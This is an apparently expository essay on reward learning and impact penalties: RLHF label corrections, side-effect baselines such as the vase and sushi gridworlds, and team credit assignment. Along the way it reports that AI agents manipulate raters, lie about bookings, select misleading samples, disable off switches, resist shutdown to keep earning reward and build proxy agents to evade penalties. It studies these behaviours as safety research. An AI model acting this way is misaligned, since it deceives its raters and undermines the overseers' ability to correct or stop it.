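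Suppose an answer is worth 3, the reward model scores it 5, and s and the weight of the correction are both 1. If the label is accurate, the correction is −2 and the policy receives 3. If raters are persuaded to give the answer 7, the correction is +2 and the policy receives 7. The correction makes the policy anticipate its labels, which improves alignment if the labels are accurate but rewards persuasion if they aren't. The lookahead version has the same weakness, because a score can rise between updates because raters noticed an answer's merits or because they were fooled.

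The design of Gauthier and colleagues' experiments rules out this problem. The labels came from a fixed formula or a frozen model and were treated as the truth, so the policy could change what it submitted to the judge but not the judge's standards. Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge that flattery is an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it.

Leaving out the steering term doesn't make the labels trustworthy, however. An answer can raise its reward by improving its own label or by changing how the reward model scores later answers, and the steering term in Gauthier and colleagues' gradient covers only the second effect. Standard training, which omits the term, still reinforces answers that manipulate their raters, because those answers' high ratings enter the data like any others. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, learned to lie about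 bookings without any steering term.

The case for restoring the term is therefore strongest where the policy can't influence the labels, for example when an automatic test checks whether a program works. If the labels come from people the policy talks to, restoring the term would add to the policy's incentive to mislead them, which exists even when the term is omitted. Removing that existing incentive requires a different source of labels, such as what people would have said under a default policy. Hahm and colleagues' experiments show that even accurate labels aren't enough if the policy controls which comparisons people see.

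Shielding raters from all influence would not solve the problem either. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to choose between videos of fast and cautious driving by a self-driving car. Those who had first seen the car crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen it drive well. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group), although the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

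Some of this influence is useful. A route along a cliff is good for a perfect driver but bad for a clumsy one, so raters need to know how well the car drives. In Dandekar and colleagues' grid-world simulation, an agent that moved at random half the time earned −7.4 when its raters knew this and −8.5 when they assumed it never moved at random. They recommend showing raters a representative sample of the agent's behaviour. Choosing a sample to hide the agent's failures would be manipulation, and a policy that gained from more favourable labels would have an incentive to do this.

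## Against what baseline should an agent's side effects be measured?

Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but they can penalise it for changing the world. The penalty then needs a standard of comparison, and some standards move with the agent's own behaviour. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

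task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β is a weight. With a suitable β, an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase just to save a few steps.

They compare three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Like counterfactual scoring, it refers to a world without the agent's influence.
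- The stepwise inaction baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

Unlike the starting-state and inaction baselines, the stepwise baseline depends on the agent's policy, because it branches off from a state that the agent's earlier actions produced.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall off and break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase would break after step 3 if left alone, but the agent takes it off at step 1. If the agent puts it straight back, the vase breaks after step 5.

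For the starting-state and inaction baselines, let the deviation be 1 at every step when the vase is intact in one world and broken in the other. The stepwise baseline has two versions. One compares only the state right after the action with the state right after doing nothing instead. The other simulates inaction forward from both states and gives a penalty of 1 for each action that changes whether the vase eventually breaks.

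| Baseline | Total if the vase stays off | Total if the agent puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 50 − 15β |
| Inaction | 50 − 17β | 50 − 2β |
| Stepwise, next state only | 50 | 50 |
| Stepwise, with forward simulation | 50 − β | 50 − 2β |

Under the inaction baseline, saving the vase counts as a deviation that lasts for 17 steps. The agent therefore scores higher if it collects its reward and then lets the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

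The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. Without forward simulation, however, it misses delayed effects. A vase is still intact one step after the agent puts it on the belt, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would lead to the same result. Turner and colleagues compare the simulated futures with and without the action at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later times.

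The starting state works well here because the task is to keep the vase as it was. It fails when something other than the agent changes the world. In another test, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so an agent judged against the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Preventing a change that the agent would not have caused is called interference.

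### The gridworld results

The size of the penalty also depends on the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, is the average over all states x of

max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It penalises lost options. Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility, uses the reward the agent could earn under each of a set of reward functions, and it normally penalises gains as well as losses.

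In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures on agents that learned by trial and error in small grids. In a third test, a box blocks the way to the goal, and an agent that takes the shortest route pushes the box into a corner and can't get it back out.

| Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the rescued vase off the belt | Yes | Depends on the measure | Yes |
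| Keep the box out of the corner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the inaction baseline, one version of relative reachability reliably avoided offsetting. This version did not count how long it takes to reach a state and penalised only losses of reachability, so rescuing the vase incurred no penalty that the agent could remove by undoing the rescue. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed the box test with every baseline. Pushing the box in any direction was irreversible, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

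In a further test, the agent could disable its off switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, whereas agents penalised for any change left it alone.

These results are proofs of concept. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β for each test based on how well the agent scored on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted, a measure nobody would have for a real system.

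### When the agent should undo its own effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argued against the stepwise baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Their example is an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Forward simulation correctly penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door. But once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and letting it break adds no further penalty. Closing the door takes an extra step, and a measure that penalises any change would penalise the agent a second time, for saving the vase. Under the inaction baseline, the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays intact, so the agent still has a reason to close the door after going outside.

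The 2020 paper therefore uses a fixed baseline policy, such as doing nothing, that runs from the start of the episode. It also derives the side-effect penalty from the possibility that people will later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns extra reward for being able to complete a randomly drawn future task, which is to reach a particular state. If reaching that state would take n steps, the task is worth γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor.

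On its own, this reward encourages interference. Suppose there are only two possible goals, "sushi uneaten" and "sushi eaten". If the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach the first goal, but if the agent prevents this, both goals remain possible. Blocking the meal pays whenever

P(uneaten) > (1 − γ) × P(eaten)

where P is the probability of drawing each goal. With γ = 0.99, the uneaten goal needs to be only a hundredth as likely as the other.

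To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy all along. If it would need n′ steps to reach the goal, the task is worth

γ^max(n, n′)

This can't exceed γ^n′, the value the real agent would get by following the baseline policy. When nothing is random, the agent therefore can't gain any future-task reward by departing from the baseline. Once the sushi is gone in the reference world, n′ is infinite for any task that needs it, so saving it earns no future-task reward.

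In the tests where exact calculation was feasible, this method avoided both interference and side effects. A neural-network approximation interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the baseline policy. It prevented side effects less reliably. In the largest puzzle, it pushed about one of three boxes into an irreversible position, while an agent with no future-task reward did this to all three.

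### Random events and unpredictable worlds

The proof doesn't cover random environments. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk into a room and knock over a vase needed for a future task. The task is worth 1 if the vase survives in both the real world and the reference world, and 0 otherwise.

| Agent's behaviour | Separate random draws | Same random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 |
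| Keeps the person out | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Breaks the vase | 0 | 0 |

If random events occur independently in the two worlds, the agent gains 0.09 by keeping the person out. If the same random events happen in both, it gains nothing by interfering and still loses by breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest refining the definition so that the baseline policy must be best for each possible sequence of random events. They don't know how to implement this outside a simulator, where a program can fix the random seed.

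In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe a problem with comparing one course of events with another. In a chaotic world, any movement may eventually change the weather, so every action produces a large deviation from inaction. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting, and a weak one may fail to prevent real harm. Following a 2017 suggestion by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, they propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over outside disturbances.

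That would mostly cancel out the effect of the weather, but it would also lose information needed in the vase example. An agent could keep the person out of the room and break the vase itself one time in ten, leaving the probability of a broken vase the same as if it had done nothing. Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put the idea into practice.

### Telling a task's results from its side effects

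A fixed baseline brings back the incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing this by changing the task reward, so that the agent is rewarded for every step the vase is safe instead of once for the rescue. If the penalty for a surviving vase is β per step, any per-step reward above β removes the incentive.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harmful side effects of keeping the task complete. Many tasks also have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing also has a reason to resist being switched off.

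Lindner and colleagues would rather use a causal graph to distinguish the effects an agent should preserve from those it may undo. The intact vase is a consequence of completing the task, so the agent shouldn't undo it. The open door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent may close it. This works in principle for tasks with a definite goal state, if someone can supply the graph, but they leave open how to handle other tasks.

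Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing from the plan's start. The agent could then close a door it had just opened, but would have no incentive to reverse something it did years ago that other people may now rely on. The penalty would still not count harm that appears after the plan ends.

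### When doing nothing is harmful

For an agent driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing usually means a crash, so the stepwise baseline is a crash at every moment. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that the agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Forward simulation adds another problem, because it assumes that the agent does nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing, and suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. That would make the comparison depend on the policy in another way.

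Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) instead take the baseline only to identify what the agent didn't cause, so a bad default outcome is not a side effect of the agent's actions. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but a bad default outcome, such as a car crash, is still not a useful standard for judging a driver.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when the default outcome is bad. In one gridworld, a person is trapped in a vat on the agent's route, and smashing the vat is irreversible. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to take the shortest path, which freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With a penalty for departing from inaction, it freed the person in only 0.3%. Adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation raised the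 figure to 99.8%. The penalty worked as intended, but the designers had to specify separately that leaving the person trapped was unacceptable.

Even with a good baseline, the size of a deviation doesn't show whether it is harmful. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen, and no choice of penalty weight would correct this.

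### The weight, and work since 2021

If the penalty's weight is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty doesn't prevent harm. A natural procedure is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the safe and useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when this happens, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

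Little recent work addresses the choice of baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites only papers from 2017 to 2020 in its review of the side-effects literature, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to offer a baseline that permits useful offsetting while preventing harmful offsetting.

Progress on the penalty weight is easier to find. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but adjusts the weight while the system runs, with guarantees on how often violations occur. *RLVP* (2026) penalises rule violations instead of deviations from a baseline, and found that training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run.

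Other recent papers question what the penalties protect. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options, which may not be the options people care about. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, in which an agent penalised for gaining power builds a second agent to act for it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that recent side-effect tests for language-model agents focus on tool calls that change something. In its own tests, reading a piece of information can permanently rule out a change the agent needs to make.

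### Credit within a team

Researchers who train teams of agents use similar baselines to measure each agent's contribution to a shared reward. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if that agent had taken some default action. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the wonderful life utility, because it is like asking how the world would have turned out if the agent had never existed. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the agent does, so an action that raises its difference reward also raises the team's reward. But someone has to choose the default action, just as they would have to define inaction for an impact penalty.

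Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, proposed a measure that needs no default, the aristocrat utility. It subtracts the team's average reward when the agent draws its action from its own policy and the others' actions stay fixed. Suppose the team earns 10 if the agent chooses action A and 4 if it chooses B, and that the agent chooses A with probability p. The average is 4 + 6p, which gives these credits:

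| Probability of A | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | −3 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −5.4 |

A's credit is always 6 higher than B's, but both credits fall as the agent chooses A more often. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that this is a problem for value-based learners, because the policy depends on the estimated value of each action and that value depends on the policy.

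Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem. They change the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed, and they often subtract a number b from that reward to reduce noise. This number is also called a baseline. Its expected contribution to the update is

−(sum over actions a of b ∇π(a)) = −b ∇(sum over a of π(a)) = −b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The number b may depend on the state, the other agents' actions and the current policy, but it must be the same for all of the agent's own possible actions, and the program must treat it as a constant, as with a stop-gradient. In the example, the update to p is 6(1 − p) from A plus 6p from B. This equals 6 for every p, which is the rate at which the team's reward rises with p.

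Foerster and colleagues tested such a baseline in small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate learner controlling each unit. Teams trained with it won more often on all four maps than teams trained with an otherwise similar method that subtracted the average value of the state. With five marines on each side, they won 81% of battles, compared with 71% for the other method. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the aristocrat utility to teams whose members act in turn, including teams of language models. Each agent's baseline is the expected reward given the actions taken before its turn, averaged over its own current policy and the later agents' responses. On Python coding problems, training regret was 61% lower than with a method that gave every agent the same credit.

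The same quantity behaves very differently as an objective. If the agent maximises its expected credit and counts the effect of p on the average, it gets

p × 6(1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−6p) = 0

for every p. The ordinary term of the gradient is 6, the steering term is −6, and the agent no longer has any reason to prefer A.

The stepwise penalty is also part of the objective. A policy-gradient baseline may depend on the current state, even though earlier actions led there, because the method subtracts it only when updating the choice made in that state. But a penalty in the reward counts towards the return of every earlier action. When the agent opens the front door, it changes the baseline for its later actions, so it can then leave the vase to break without further penalty.
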